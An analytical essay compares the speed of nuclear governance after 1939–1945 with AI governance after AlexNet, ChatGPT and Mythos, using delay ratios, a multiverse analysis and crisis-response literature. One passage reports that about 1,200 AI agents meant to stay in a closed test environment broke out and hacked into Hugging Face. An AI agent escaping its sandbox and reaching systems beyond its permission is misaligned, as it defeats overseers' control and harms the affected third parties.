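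These figures measure AI governance up to a signature and nuclear governance up to an entry into force, a mismatch that this time favours AI. Using 26 October 1956, when the IAEA's statute opened for signature, shortens each nuclear delay by 276 days. All eleven verdicts stay the same, but the delay from AlexNet is then only 40 days shorter than the delay from the pile.

### Reporting every defensible choice

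Psychologists and statisticians call this way of laying out results a multiverse analysis. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016), Steegen, Tuerlinckx, Gelman and Vanpaemel point out that researchers usually have to prepare raw data before analysing them. They must decide whom to exclude, where to draw the line between groups and how to code the answers, and several options are usually reasonable. Each combination of options produces a slightly different data set. Most papers report results from only one, but Steegen and colleagues propose running the analysis on all of them and showing every result.

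Steegen and colleagues used the example of a published claim that women's religious and political views vary with the menstrual cycle. The original researchers had chosen, among other things, one way of estimating fertile days and one way of deciding who counted as single. When Steegen and colleagues also ran the alternatives, they found that the evidence depended heavily on choices nobody had a strong reason to make either way.

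Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson set out a related method in *Specification Curve Analysis* (2020). A specification is one complete set of analytical choices. The researcher lists the specifications that are sensible, statistically valid and not redundant, and plots their estimates in order of size. A panel below the curve shows which choices produced each estimate, so a reader can see whether the high estimates all share one choice. As an example, they re-examined a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Most specifications estimated more deaths from hurricanes with feminine names, but very few of the results were statistically significant.

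Their method also shuffles the data many times to test whether the whole curve could have arisen by chance. Two technologies provide too little data for that, so only the descriptive part of the method is useful here. For the first law, the twelve ratios from lowest to highest are 0.20, 0.24, 0.38, 0.46, 0.60, 1.14, 1.41, 1.69, 1.69, 3.23, 4.24 and 12.01. None of the five lowest uses AlexNet or Hiroshima as a start date. The two ratios of 1.69 come from pairings with no start date in common, AlexNet against the letter and ChatGPT against Hiroshima.

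A fuller multiverse also varies the end events, for example by adding the UN's creation of a body by resolution. The nuclear case is the UN Atomic Energy Commission of January 1946. The AI case is the General Assembly resolution on a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Magliveras dates to 26 August 2025. The two cases match well, though neither involves an agency founded by treaty. The UN acted 171 days after Hiroshima and exactly 1,000 days after ChatGPT's release.

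| Nuclear end event | AI end event | Pairings in which AI is faster |
|---|---|---|
| US Atomic Energy Act signed | EU AI Act in force | 5 of 12 |
| US Atomic Energy Act signed | EU AI Act signed | 5 of 12 |
| US Atomic Energy Act signed | EU duties on general-purpose models apply | 5 of 12 |
| US Atomic Energy Act signed | China's generative AI rules in force | 8 of 12 |
| US commission at work | UK institute announced | 8 of 12 |
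| US commission created by law | UK institute announced | 8 of 12 |
| French commissariat founded | UK institute announced | 5 of 12 |
| UN Atomic Energy Commission | UN panel and dialogue on AI | 5 of 12 |
| IAEA statute in force | Shanghai agreement signed | 11 of 12 |
| IAEA statute opened for signature | Shanghai agreement signed | 11 of 12 |
| IAEA statute in force | No agency yet | None (1 slower, 11 open) |

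The scores of five and eight recur because the same three pairings depend on which AI rules are used: ChatGPT against Hiroshima, GPT-4 against Hiroshima, and GPT-3 against the pile. AI governance is slower in all three when measured to the EU AI Act, but faster when measured to China's rules, which took effect almost a year earlier.

Other results are much steadier. Wherever the AI end event has happened, AI is faster when GPT-3 is paired with the letter, or when ChatGPT or GPT-4 is paired with either the letter or the pile. Pairing AlexNet with Hiroshima makes AI slower in every row, including the last. A writer who uses one of these six pairings may still have matched the wrong events, but the result does not depend on whether an agreement is dated by its signature or its entry into force.

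AI governance was faster in 71 of 132 combinations, but that count is meaningless because the combinations are not separate pieces of evidence. The twelve ratios in each table come from only three nuclear delays and four AI delays. If AI governance is faster in one pairing, it must also be faster with any later AI start date or any earlier nuclear one. All twelve results for the first law follow from three break-even dates, so they are not twelve separate observations.

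The totals also depend on how many similar dates are on the list. ChatGPT and GPT-4 are 104 days apart and always give the same result for the first law. Dropping GPT-4 changes the score from five of twelve (42%) to three of nine (33%). Keeping GPT-4 and adding the discovery of fission, seven months before the letter, changes it to eight of sixteen (50%). Neither change adds information about how fast a government acted.

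Counting each pairing as one vote would also give weak pairings the same weight as strong ones. For example, pairing ChatGPT, a consumer product, with the Chicago reactor, which was secret, would count as much as pairing AlexNet with the discovery of fission. Weighting the pairings by plausibility would be better, but someone would have to justify the weights on grounds other than the arithmetic.

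## Matching starting events by the part they played

One way to match starting events is by the part each played in the history of its technology. Five parts matter for governance: experts warn a government, an experiment proves the principle, a dangerous capability first works, the public learns of that capability, and the capability causes mass harm. Two starting events are comparable if they played the same part.

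| Part | Nuclear event | AI event |
|---|---|---|
| Experts warn a government | Einstein–Szilárd letter, 2 August 1939 | Disputed, perhaps the statement on extinction risk, 30 May 2023 |
| The principle is proved | Chicago pile, 2 December 1942 | AlexNet, 30 September 2012, or GPT-3, 28 May 2020 |
| A dangerous capability first works | Trinity test, 16 July 1945 | Disputed, perhaps GPT-4, 14 March 2023, or Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 |
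| The public learns of it | Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 |
| It causes mass harm | Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | No agreed event |

Hiroshima fills two rows, and the first working bomb had exploded only 21 days earlier. Counting from the weapon, the news or the deaths therefore gives nearly the same result, so a writer who starts in the summer of 1945 doesn't have to specify which one they mean. For AI the writer does have to specify, because ChatGPT and Mythos Preview are 3.4 years apart and the last row is empty.

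The order of events also differs between the two cases. The nuclear events happened in the order of the table, so a delay counted from an event higher in the table is always longer than one counted from an event lower down. In AI, the public had been using ChatGPT for six months when the best-known expert warning appeared. The EU AI Act came into force 610 days after the public learned of the technology and 429 days after that warning.

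Matching the starting events by the part they played leaves five pairings, with the following delay ratios. In the last column, the signing in Shanghai counts as the founding of an international agency.

| Part | Pairing | First law | First state body | First international agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1939 letter and 2023 statement | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Proof | Chicago pile and AlexNet | 3.23 | 2.72 | 0.94 |
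| Proof | Chicago pile and GPT-3 | 1.14 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Capability | Trinity and GPT-4 | 1.33 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Public | Hiroshima and ChatGPT | 1.69 | 0.66 | 0.30 |

The results are more consistent across these matches than across the full set of pairings. AI governance was slower than nuclear governance to produce a first law in every match except the warning, and faster to produce a first state body in every match except AlexNet. The result for state bodies is fragile, though, because it reverses in three of those four matches if the French commissariat is used instead of the American commission.

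### The 1939 letter and the 2023 statement

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Like the letter, the statement reached the top of government. When Roosevelt learned what Einstein had written, he told his military adviser, "This requires action" (National Archives' *Found in the Archives* (2011)). Ursula von der Leyen (2023), the president of the European Commission, read the 2023 statement to the European Parliament that September. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, quoted it on 26 October and said that leaders had a responsibility to take such warnings seriously and to act. In the same speech he announced that Britain would establish the AI Safety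 Institute. (The date used for the institute is that of the Bletchley summit a week later. Counting to the speech changes no verdict.)

Britain and the EU had both started before the warning came. Sunak's £100 million taskforce, which became the institute, began five weeks before the statement, and the AI Act was two years into its passage when von der Leyen thanked Parliament for its work on it. A delay counted from May 2023 therefore covers only the end of each process.

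Governments had also heard the worry much earlier. In October 2016 the White House discussed superintelligence in its report on AI and set the matter aside. Counting from that report, the EU AI Act took 2,850 days, and the ratio for the first law rises from 0.17 to 1.12. Starting from any AI warning before August 2017 makes AI governance slower than nuclear governance on this match, so a writer who picks 2023 needs a reason for ignoring the earlier warnings.

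In his speech, Sunak stressed that the people warning of these risks included many of the technology's biggest developers. That suggests starting the clock when leading practitioners put their names to a warning, publicly or privately. This rule would exclude Szilárd's 1936 warning to the British authorities, which is not usually used as the nuclear start date because leading physicists thought his scheme unworkable. It would admit both the letter and the statement. It might also admit the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training, but that came only ten weeks before the statement and raises the ratio to just 0.19.

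Einstein and the signatories of the 2023 statement still wanted very different things. Einstein believed the German government was supporting uranium research and urged Roosevelt to do the same, according to OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, a US Energy Department history page. After the war, Ord notes, Einstein said he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb. The signatories wanted governments to reduce a risk. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives its aims as opening up discussion and making it widely known that many experts take the most severe risks seriously.

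Niels Bohr's appeal of 1944 is closer in purpose to the 2023 statement, since he asked Churchill and Roosevelt to open talks on international control before anyone used the bomb. The Atomic Energy Act came about 2.2 years after he met Churchill in May 1944, compared with 1.2 years from the 2023 statement to the EU AI Act. AI governance is still faster by this comparison, but by a factor of about two instead of six.

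### The Chicago pile and AlexNet or GPT-3

The physicists who built the pile were trying to answer a question they had stated in advance. According to the Nuclear Museum, Szilárd and Einstein had asked for government support for a large experiment to find out whether a sustained chain reaction was possible. Fermi's team answered that question in a single afternoon. AlexNet's creators were trying to win a contest, and their entry counts as a proof only because of what other people later did with the method.

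GPT-3 is the better match because OpenAI's comparison of model sizes tested a general principle that other developers could use. The result was a trend, which is less clear-cut than a reactor test, where the chain reaction either sustains itself or doesn't. With GPT-3 as the proof, the time from proof to first law differs by only 188 days between AI and nuclear technology.

A difference that small depends on which reactor one counts from. Ord notes that a German reactor produced more neutrons than it absorbed in April 1942, three months before an American one did. If the German result is the proof of principle, the nuclear delay is longer than the AI one and AI governance was faster, but if the American result is, AI governance was slower. The two delays are equal if the nuclear one starts on 28 May 1942, which falls between the two results. It would be foolish to draw conclusions about legislatures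 from the timing of results at two wartime laboratories.

The pile was also secret, whereas anybody could download the GPT-3 paper. Deducting the 978 secret days to correct for this leaves 360 days, which is the delay from Hiroshima. The pairing would then match a proof of principle with a public revelation, and the ratio would rise to 4.24. Using the proof match therefore means counting the secret years as part of the American state's delay.

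### The search for a counterpart to Trinity

The scientists who tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico knew what success would look like, but nobody has a comparable test for a dangerous AI capability. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, explains part of the difficulty in an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). The IAEA can use physics to define, mostly in advance, how much uranium or plutonium is a "significant" quantity. For AI, the amount of computing power is a much poorer guide, because data, training methods and system design also matter.

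GPT-4's exam results and the software flaws that Mythos Preview found therefore mark two stages in AI's rising capability, and a writer can choose either as the moment when AI became dangerous. Starting from GPT-4 gives a ratio of 1.33 for the first law, but starting from Mythos Preview gives no ratio because the EU had legislated before it existed. A new law responding to Mythos Preview would have to be signed by 23 April 2027 to match the 381 days from Trinity to the Atomic Energy Act.

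Panda adds that when a far more powerful AI system first appears, news of it may not spread at once. There is a nuclear precedent. After the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, American aircraft picked up radioactive particles, but analysts disagreed about whether they came from a weapon or an accident, and Truman seems to have still doubted well after 1949 that the Soviets had the bomb. If the starting event that historians eventually choose is an AI capability that its developers are now keeping secret, people today cannot count from it.

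### Hiroshima and ChatGPT

Legislators have to know that there is something to legislate about, and this match starts both clocks when they all found out. In both cases, officials were already working on a law. By May 1945, members of the War Department's Interim Committee, which advised Truman on the bomb, were drafting legislation that would have kept atomic research under military influence, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The European Commission had published its proposed AI law nineteen months before ChatGPT was released.

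Public attention then changed both drafts. The chairman of the House committee allowed one day of hearings on the army's bill, 9 October 1945. Szilárd and other scientists protested, groups such as the League of Women Voters and the General Federation of Women's Clubs supported them, and the chairman added a second day. Truman eventually dropped the bill in favour of one that gave civilians control. In Europe, public attention after ChatGPT's release led to the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models.

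Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, quotes two experts who argue that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a capability that anyone can use and improve. Americans heard about the atomic bomb on 6 August 1945, but their government kept control of it, whereas the public could use ChatGPT as soon as OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. Legislators therefore faced different tasks. Truman wrote to Senator McMahon in February 1946 that the government must be the only owner and producer of fissionable material (Truman Library, 1946). Congress was deciding which officials should run a government monopoly, while the EU had to write rules for private companies, some of them foreign, and for their customers.

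This is a good reason not to read the ratio of 1.69 as a sign that Europeans were less attentive than Americans. The match still works for dating public knowledge, which began on a known day in both cases. A more serious objection is that the bombing of Hiroshima killed tens of thousands of people and ChatGPT's release did not. If those deaths were what moved Congress, the pairing matches the public announcement of 6 August but not what prompted Congress to act. Even with that reservation, it is the best of the five pairings for judging how quickly politicians respond in public.

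### If AI has not yet had its bomb

All these matches assume that AI's counterpart to the summer of 1945 is in the past. Some scholars who compare the two technologies seem to think otherwise. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, by Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviews 43 English-language works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI governance. She says three of them, by Grace, Ord, and Zaidi and Dafoe, study the years from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first bomb test in 1945, when scientists knew that a bomb was possible in theory and tried to control or even prevent it. Hatz writes that this period "implicitly" stands for AI's present, when researchers expect much more powerful systems to arrive soon.

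The word "implicitly" matters because this is Hatz's reading of the authors. Ord compares the history of the bomb to a traveller's account of a nearby land and says it should not serve as a map. Zaidi and Dafoe fit the description only in part, because most of their period, 1944 to 1951, came after Hiroshima. Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023) reprints the abstract that gives those dates.

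If AI today stands where nuclear physics stood between 1938 and 1945, it has not reached the point from which people usually count nuclear delays. The EU AI Act and the British institute would then have come before AI's equivalent of Hiroshima, as if Congress had passed an atomic energy act in 1943. Their delays would be negative, so a ratio between them and the nuclear delays would make no sense. The EU AI Act had been in force for 2.3 years by December 2026, so on this view it would precede the equivalent event by at least that long, while the American atomic energy law came a year after Hiroshima.

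If AI is now in its 1939, its counterpart to Hiroshima is still in the future. Measured from that date, every existing AI institution looks early, however slowly its founders worked, so looking early doesn't show that AI governance is succeeding. An early law may also address the wrong thing. Sunak gave this as a reason not to hurry, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". The members of Congress who voted in 1946 at least knew what an atomic bomb did. Writers often claim both that AI is now in its 1939 and that the EU is slow because Congress needed only a year after Hiroshima, but these claims are inconsistent.

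Other scholars look to later points in nuclear history. Hatz finds that recent studies more often draw on the IAEA, the NPT and arms control treaties, and suggests that the most relevant comparison may be changing faster than researchers can publish. "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal, borrows its name and structure from Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. That speech came 8.3 years after Hiroshima, more than twice the time that has passed since ChatGPT's release. An author can borrow a policy without claiming that AI has reached the same stage, but readers can easily infer that claim.

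Looser comparisons leave the starting event unclear. Röhrlich describes experts and journalists who liken AI now to nuclear technology "in the 1940s". At the start of that decade nobody had a bomb, then the United States did, and by the end the Soviet Union did too.

### Counting from the first formal proposal

Another method starts the clock when somebody formally proposes the law or agency, instead of at a technological event. Such proposals usually leave a text and a date. The table also gives an earlier proposal for each end event, because it is debatable which proposal counts as the first.

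| End event | Usual starting proposal | Delay | Earlier proposal | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act signed | McMahon bill, 20 December 1945 | 224 days (about 7 months) | McMahon's earlier bill, reported on 7 September 1945 | 328 days |
| EU AI Act in force | Commission's proposal, 21 April 2021 | 3.3 years | Commission's white paper, February 2020 | 4.4 years |
| IAEA statute in force | Eisenhower's speech, 8 December 1953 | 3.6 years | Baruch Plan, 14 June 1946 | 11.1 years |

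For the first law, this method gives a firmer result than any technological start date. The EU took 5.3 times as long as Congress. Using the earlier proposals on one side or both gives a ratio between 3.7 and 7.3, so AI governance is slower whichever documents one picks.

The seven months is the least certain of the nuclear figures for that law. *Use of Atomic Energy* (1945), in New Zealand's Evening Post, reported that McMahon had already introduced a bill at the start of September to put atomic energy under federal control and ban private exploitation. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a page from The President and the Bomb on the history of presidential control of nuclear weapons, describes nearly a year of negotiation and drafts, which fits the September bill better than the December one.

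The choice of proposal matters more for the IAEA. According to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Age Timeline* (1993), Eisenhower suggested that the nuclear powers hand over uranium and other materials to an agency, which would share them for use in farming, medicine and the like. By the IAEA's own account, the drafting of its statute began after that speech, and a group of twelve nations presented the draft in October 1956. But Baruch had proposed an international atomic authority seven years before Eisenhower spoke. One can argue that his plan was for a much more powerful body and that its failure ended the matter. Even so, starting from the proposal that succeeded introduces a bias, because it leaves out the years diplomats spent on failed ones.

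The IAEA is a treaty organisation and the EU AI Act is a law, so their similar times of 3.6 and 3.3 years don't show that nuclear and AI governance moved at similar speeds. The Shanghai organisation is a better counterpart to the IAEA, and it went from proposal to signature more quickly.

Japan's government has used a count of this kind to praise its own diplomacy. In May 2023, G7 leaders meeting in Hiroshima launched the Hiroshima AI Process to agree on rules for advanced AI. By December they had a framework with guiding principles for everyone who develops or uses AI and a more detailed code of conduct for developers. In a Government of Japan article, Matsuo Yutaka, a University of Tokyo professor who chairs the government's AI Strategy Council, says it is of paramount significance that this took just seven months, because "speed is of the essence".

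The G7 took seven months, as did Congress with the McMahon bill, but the G7 produced neither a law nor a treaty. A closer nuclear counterpart is the joint declaration on atomic energy that the United States, Britain and Canada issued in November 1945, 43 days after Truman announced his plan for talks. The G7 was not especially quick by this comparison, although three wartime allies could agree more easily than seven countries and the EU, and their declaration had no code of conduct attached.

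These counts measure the speed of a procedure, and procedures differ for reasons that have little to do with the technology. The Senate approved the McMahon bill on 1 June 1946 and the House on 20 July, and Truman signed it twelve days later, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history. In the EU, a directly elected parliament and the ministers of 27 states have to agree on one text. The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, took 1.9 years from proposal to entry into force, and the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, took 4.3 years. The AI Act took 3.3 years, which is ordinary for a major EU digital law, so much of the gap with 1946 comes from differences between EU and US lawmaking.

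The method also leaves out the wait before each proposal. McMahon introduced his bill in December, 136 days after Hiroshima, but Eisenhower gave his speech 70% of the way through the twelve years between Hiroshima and the IAEA. The Commission made its proposal 8.6 years after AlexNet. Von der Leyen had promised in 2019 to set out a legislative approach within her first hundred days in office, and she kept that promise with the white paper, but the bill came almost seventeen months after she started. The 3.3 years include none of this waiting. A government that ignored a dangerous technology for a decade and then passed a law within a month of its proposal would score better on this measure than Congress did in 1946.

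## Whether AI has had an event like Hiroshima

No AI event has yet killed people on anything like the scale of the bombings of August 1945. People who count from ChatGPT's release substitute the moment when the technology became widely known. Anyone who rejects that substitute has to say that AI's counterpart to Hiroshima is still to come and that the start date for AI governance has not yet arrived.

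In July 2026 Yvette Cooper, then Britain's foreign secretary, wrote about an AI Hiroshima as something that had not yet happened. In *Britain's place in the new world order* (2026), an essay for the London think tank Chatham House, she argued that countries agreed on nuclear rules only after Hiroshima had shown them the technology's power. "We cannot afford to wait for an AI equivalent of Hiroshima before we act," she wrote, as quoted in Bernama's *UK's Cooper*. She added that the global powers had no such agreements on AI. (Ten days later 29 states, not including the United States, signed the Shanghai agreement.) She wanted both Washington and Beijing to take part, but she also told Britain to expect less from Washington, according to The Next Web's *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' and calls for global rules*.

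Cooper has the order of events right, at least for public agreements. The Quebec Agreement came two years before Hiroshima, but it was a secret pact between two allies. The causal claim also has some support. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, name deep fear of nuclear war as a key motive for founding the IAEA and for the NPT. Hiroshima may have been necessary for agreement, but it was clearly not enough, since the first talks failed within months and the IAEA came twelve years after the bombing and the NPT almost 23.

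In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, the historian Garton Ash (2026) doubts that even a disaster on the scale of Hiroshima would unite states against the danger of AI. He puts the chance of some AI disaster above 90%. He blames competition between companies for profit and between the United States and China for power. He points out that only a few states had nuclear weapons, and that they controlled them tightly.

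The nuclear record supports his pessimism even without the companies. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, and it still could not reach an agreement with the Soviet Union. The two governments had also drawn opposite lessons from Hiroshima. Two weeks after the bombing, Stalin set up a special committee under Lavrentiy Beria to build a Soviet bomb as fast as possible. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, imagines a similar reaction to an AI disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say that the danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI for defence.

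### What turns a crisis into an agreement

Garton Ash was responding to a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, which he calls sober but too optimistic. They argue that binding international rules on AI are close to impossible at present, because the United States has no incentive to constrain its own industry by treaty and China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential models. They think a crisis could break the deadlock by making inaction worse than cooperation. They do not wish for one, and they warn that a crisis is likely to produce rules, which may be bad if nobody has prepared.

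The Chatham House paper's evidence comes mainly from three crises. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks failed in all the major economies at once, regulators already had emergency powers, and experts understood how the trouble spread. Large reforms followed. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but few international rules followed because no institution had jurisdiction. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts but led to few lasting international arrangements, which the paper attributes to disputed origins, distrust of experts and a weak World Health Organization.

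The number of deaths therefore does not predict the response. The paper instead lists four features that make a lasting response more likely:

- the problem is clear and undeniable;
- the harm falls equally on all the major powers;
- it happens in a field where people already trust technical experts;
- institutions for coordination already exist in that field.

Hiroshima met two of the four conditions on the list. Nobody could deny what the bomb did, and physicists had enormous prestige. But only one country had the weapon, so the danger was far from equal, and the United Nations did not formally exist until October 1945. The list would therefore predict the long delay that followed.

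The Chernobyl reactor disaster of 1986, which the paper mentions more briefly, is a second example of the delay between a nuclear crisis and an international response. The dates below are for the first notable international result of each crisis.

| Shock | International result | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | IAEA statute in force, 29 July 1957 | 12.0 years |
| Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | Convention on early notification of nuclear accidents adopted, 26 September 1986 | 5 months |
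| Collapse of Lehman Brothers, 15 September 2008 | G20 leaders agree to set up the Financial Stability Board, 2 April 2009 | 6.5 months |
| COVID-19 emergency declared, 30 January 2020 | Pandemic Agreement adopted, 20 May 2025 | 5.3 years |

These results differ in kind. The Financial Stability Board replaced an existing forum and has no founding treaty, while the Chernobyl convention requires states to report accidents but created no agency. Even so, governments took five months after Chernobyl and twelve years after Hiroshima, a large difference for one technology. By 1986 the IAEA existed and could host the negotiations. If speed depends this much on which institutions already exist, the twelve years after Hiroshima are a poor guide to how long governments would take after an AI disaster.

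Wilkinson and colleagues studied only three main cases, and they chose them partly because the responses differed. A study of crises also cannot show that agreement requires a crisis, and the paper describes a counterexample. American officials had drafted an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, years before states adopted a version of it at Kigali in 2016. The states agreed to phase down a family of industrial gases even though no sudden disaster had prompted them. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the case as a model for AI, because a treaty that has already been drafted can be signed quickly when the politics change.

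### Institutions that came before any disaster

The lack of an AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima can be seen as good news for AI governance, because its institutions were set up before any such disaster. Their delays, measured from the date of the disaster, are therefore negative. The table assumes that such a disaster happened on 5 December 2026.

| AI end event | Delay from the supposed disaster | Delay of the nuclear counterpart from Hiroshima |
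|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute announced | −3.1 years | 1.4 years |
| EU AI Act in force | −2.3 years | 1.0 year |
| Shanghai agreement signed | −0.4 years | 12.0 years |

If the disaster comes later, all three AI figures fall further below zero. Each day without a disaster therefore counts in favour of AI governance, even if officials do nothing that day. This contrasts oddly with the parity dates, where each day without an international agency counts against AI governance.

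Wartime secrecy also partly explains the figures in the nuclear column, because it ruled out an atomic energy law before Hiroshima. The EU debated its AI law in public, so it deserves little credit for doing better than a legislature that did not know there was anything to regulate.

A fairer comparison would include the nuclear controls that were possible under secrecy, which also have negative delays because they came before the event. American physicists began censoring their own papers on fission about 5.1 years before Hiroshima. Britain's institute will match that lead only if no AI disaster happens before about the end of 2028. The two efforts were organized very differently, but both depended on researchers' voluntary cooperation.

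The difference remains even after allowing for secrecy. Governments could see AI coming, and some used the time to pass laws and hire people who can test models. If one of those countries had an AI disaster tomorrow, it would already have institutions that the United States lacked in August 1945.

On an unfavourable reading, governments took these measures in calm conditions, and nothing shows how the measures would work in an emergency. The British institute has gained a good deal of trust. It was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), and Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes tests for chemical, biological and cyber risks. But finding a danger before a model's release is different from managing a disaster afterwards. Wilkinson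 and colleagues recommend giving such institutes a formal role in crises, with funding for it, and drawing up procedures for shutting models down.

Even less is ready at the international level. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares AI with humanitarian relief, where one agency leads on shelter, another on health and so on. AI has no equivalent of this system, which relief organisations adopted after a poor response to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami.

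Governments also have time to change their minds before a disaster happens. Wilkinson and colleagues write that the EU has been shifting its focus from safety towards competitiveness, and that the British government promised AI regulation but then concentrated on American investment. A law passed several years before a disaster may be weaker by the time the disaster happens.

The nuclear record cannot show how worrying this is because it has no example of how long governance takes without a disaster. Nobody knows how long Congress would have taken if the war had ended before the bomb was ready. Other technologies might help if they are chosen carefully. Afina and Lewis suggest the US Food and Drug Administration as a better model for AI than the IAEA, but its delay also begins with a disaster. In June 1938, Congress gave the agency the power to demand evidence of safety before a drug goes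 on sale, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent had killed about a hundred people the previous autumn. The rules on human gene editing, which Afina and Lewis also suggest as a model, would be a better place to look for a delay that doesn't begin with a disaster.

### Harm that never gets a date

Hiroshima is a convenient start date because a single explosion did the damage and Truman announced it the same day. AI may never have a comparable event. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, sees the harms of AI as already widespread and multiplying, with no killer machine among them. If the damage happens this way, a count that starts at an AI Hiroshima will never begin, and no government can be judged late. Climate change has also done damage without a single event to mark its start, and Wilkinson and colleagues cite it as a warning because states have made commitments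 that fall well short of the problem.

A sudden disaster could also be hard to recognise as an AI disaster. Ferguson (2026), in *AIpocalypse Now*, expects AI to cause the next global financial crisis and the next pandemic, and perhaps the next world war. Historians would have to decide whether to classify such an event as an AI disaster or as a financial crisis, a pandemic or a war. If somebody designed a pathogen with a chatbot's help and it caused an epidemic, governments might at first disagree about its origin, as they did with COVID-19.

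Even the financial crisis has no single start date. The table above counts from the collapse of Lehman Brothers, 6.5 months before the Financial Stability Board was created. Counting from 9 August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas froze three investment funds, lengthens the delay to about twenty months.

The first unmistakable AI disaster could be human extinction. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary who favours a ban on superintelligence, writes that humanity has so far been lucky with nuclear weapons and will get no second chance to avoid extinction by an AI beyond its control. If he is right, governance has to come before that disaster, so a delay measured from the disaster would have to be negative.

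### Whether Mythos supplied the shock

Some people date the start to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The best evidence for this is in Washington, where a run of official measures followed. That fits a remark Rinehart recalls, that nobody cared about AI before Mythos. The White House issued its executive order on advanced AI 56 days after the announcement, close to the 58 days between Hiroshima and Truman's message to Congress on atomic energy. But Truman asked for a law and a commission with sweeping powers, whereas the order set up a voluntary scheme.

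The effect went beyond Washington. Ministers from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, discussed access to AI models in their 2026 statement, which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, calls very unusual. Earlier statements had mostly treated AI as something to study or as an aid to other crimes. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, whose models were most in dispute, says AI has gone from a foreseen risk to a live one. Naughton (2026), in *Wednesday 26 August, 2026*, reproduces a chart in which the number of publicly recorded software flaws rises almost vertically after Mythos appeared. That is a real change, but the chart counts flaws rather than attacks, and finding a flaw allows somebody to repair it.

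Another alarming event followed in July, when about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Bryant, 2026, *The Perfect Apocalypse*). The agents were OpenAI's, according to Garton Ash. He wrote his column after this incident, and Cooper wrote her essay three months after the Mythos announcement. Both were very worried about AI, but both still described its Hiroshima as a future event.

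None of these events had many victims. That matters partly because most people had to take Anthropic's word, or an expert's, for what Mythos could do, while anyone who saw a photograph of Hiroshima understood what the bomb could do. A harmless incident can also reassure people. One commenter on the forum post *AI Hiroshima (Does A Vivid Example Of Destruction Forestall Apocalypse?)* argues that any disaster short of catastrophe is evidence that "disasters are recoverable".

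Physicists debated a related question before the bomb fell. In June 1945 a group in Chicago led by James Franck, which included Szilárd, proposed demonstrating the weapon to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. Oppenheimer, Fermi and two colleagues replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. They were concerned with Japan's surrender, so their reply does not show whether a demonstration would have persuaded diplomats to pursue arms control.

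The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 suggests that fear of a disaster can sometimes be enough to bring about an agreement. No city was destroyed, yet within eight months the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to set up an emergency hotline. But people already knew from Hiroshima and Nagasaki what a nuclear weapon did to a city, whereas no comparable AI disaster had happened before Mythos.

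If Mythos does count as the shock, governments still have time to match 1946. A first American AI law would have to be signed by 2 April 2027 to equal the 360 days from Hiroshima to the Atomic Energy Act. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) was still discussing in December how Britain might help secure global guardrails, and said this would need American and Chinese support. The lack of global guardrails by then is only weak evidence against counting Mythos as the shock, since eight months after Hiroshima there was only a declaration by three allies and a UN commission that was about to fail.

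### How to tell that the clock has started

The test for whether AI has had an event like Hiroshima has to rest on the event itself, and the observer has to write the test down beforehand. Choosing whichever event made governments act would be circular, because it would leave out every shock that governments ignored, and the remaining delays would be bound to look short.

Schwab, Gomez and colleagues argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that thresholds can be designed to pick out the incidents that need several countries to act together. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to define in advance the conditions that would trigger emergency powers. Both proposals are meant to speed up the response, but the same kind of threshold would also give historians a start date that nobody chose to suit an argument.

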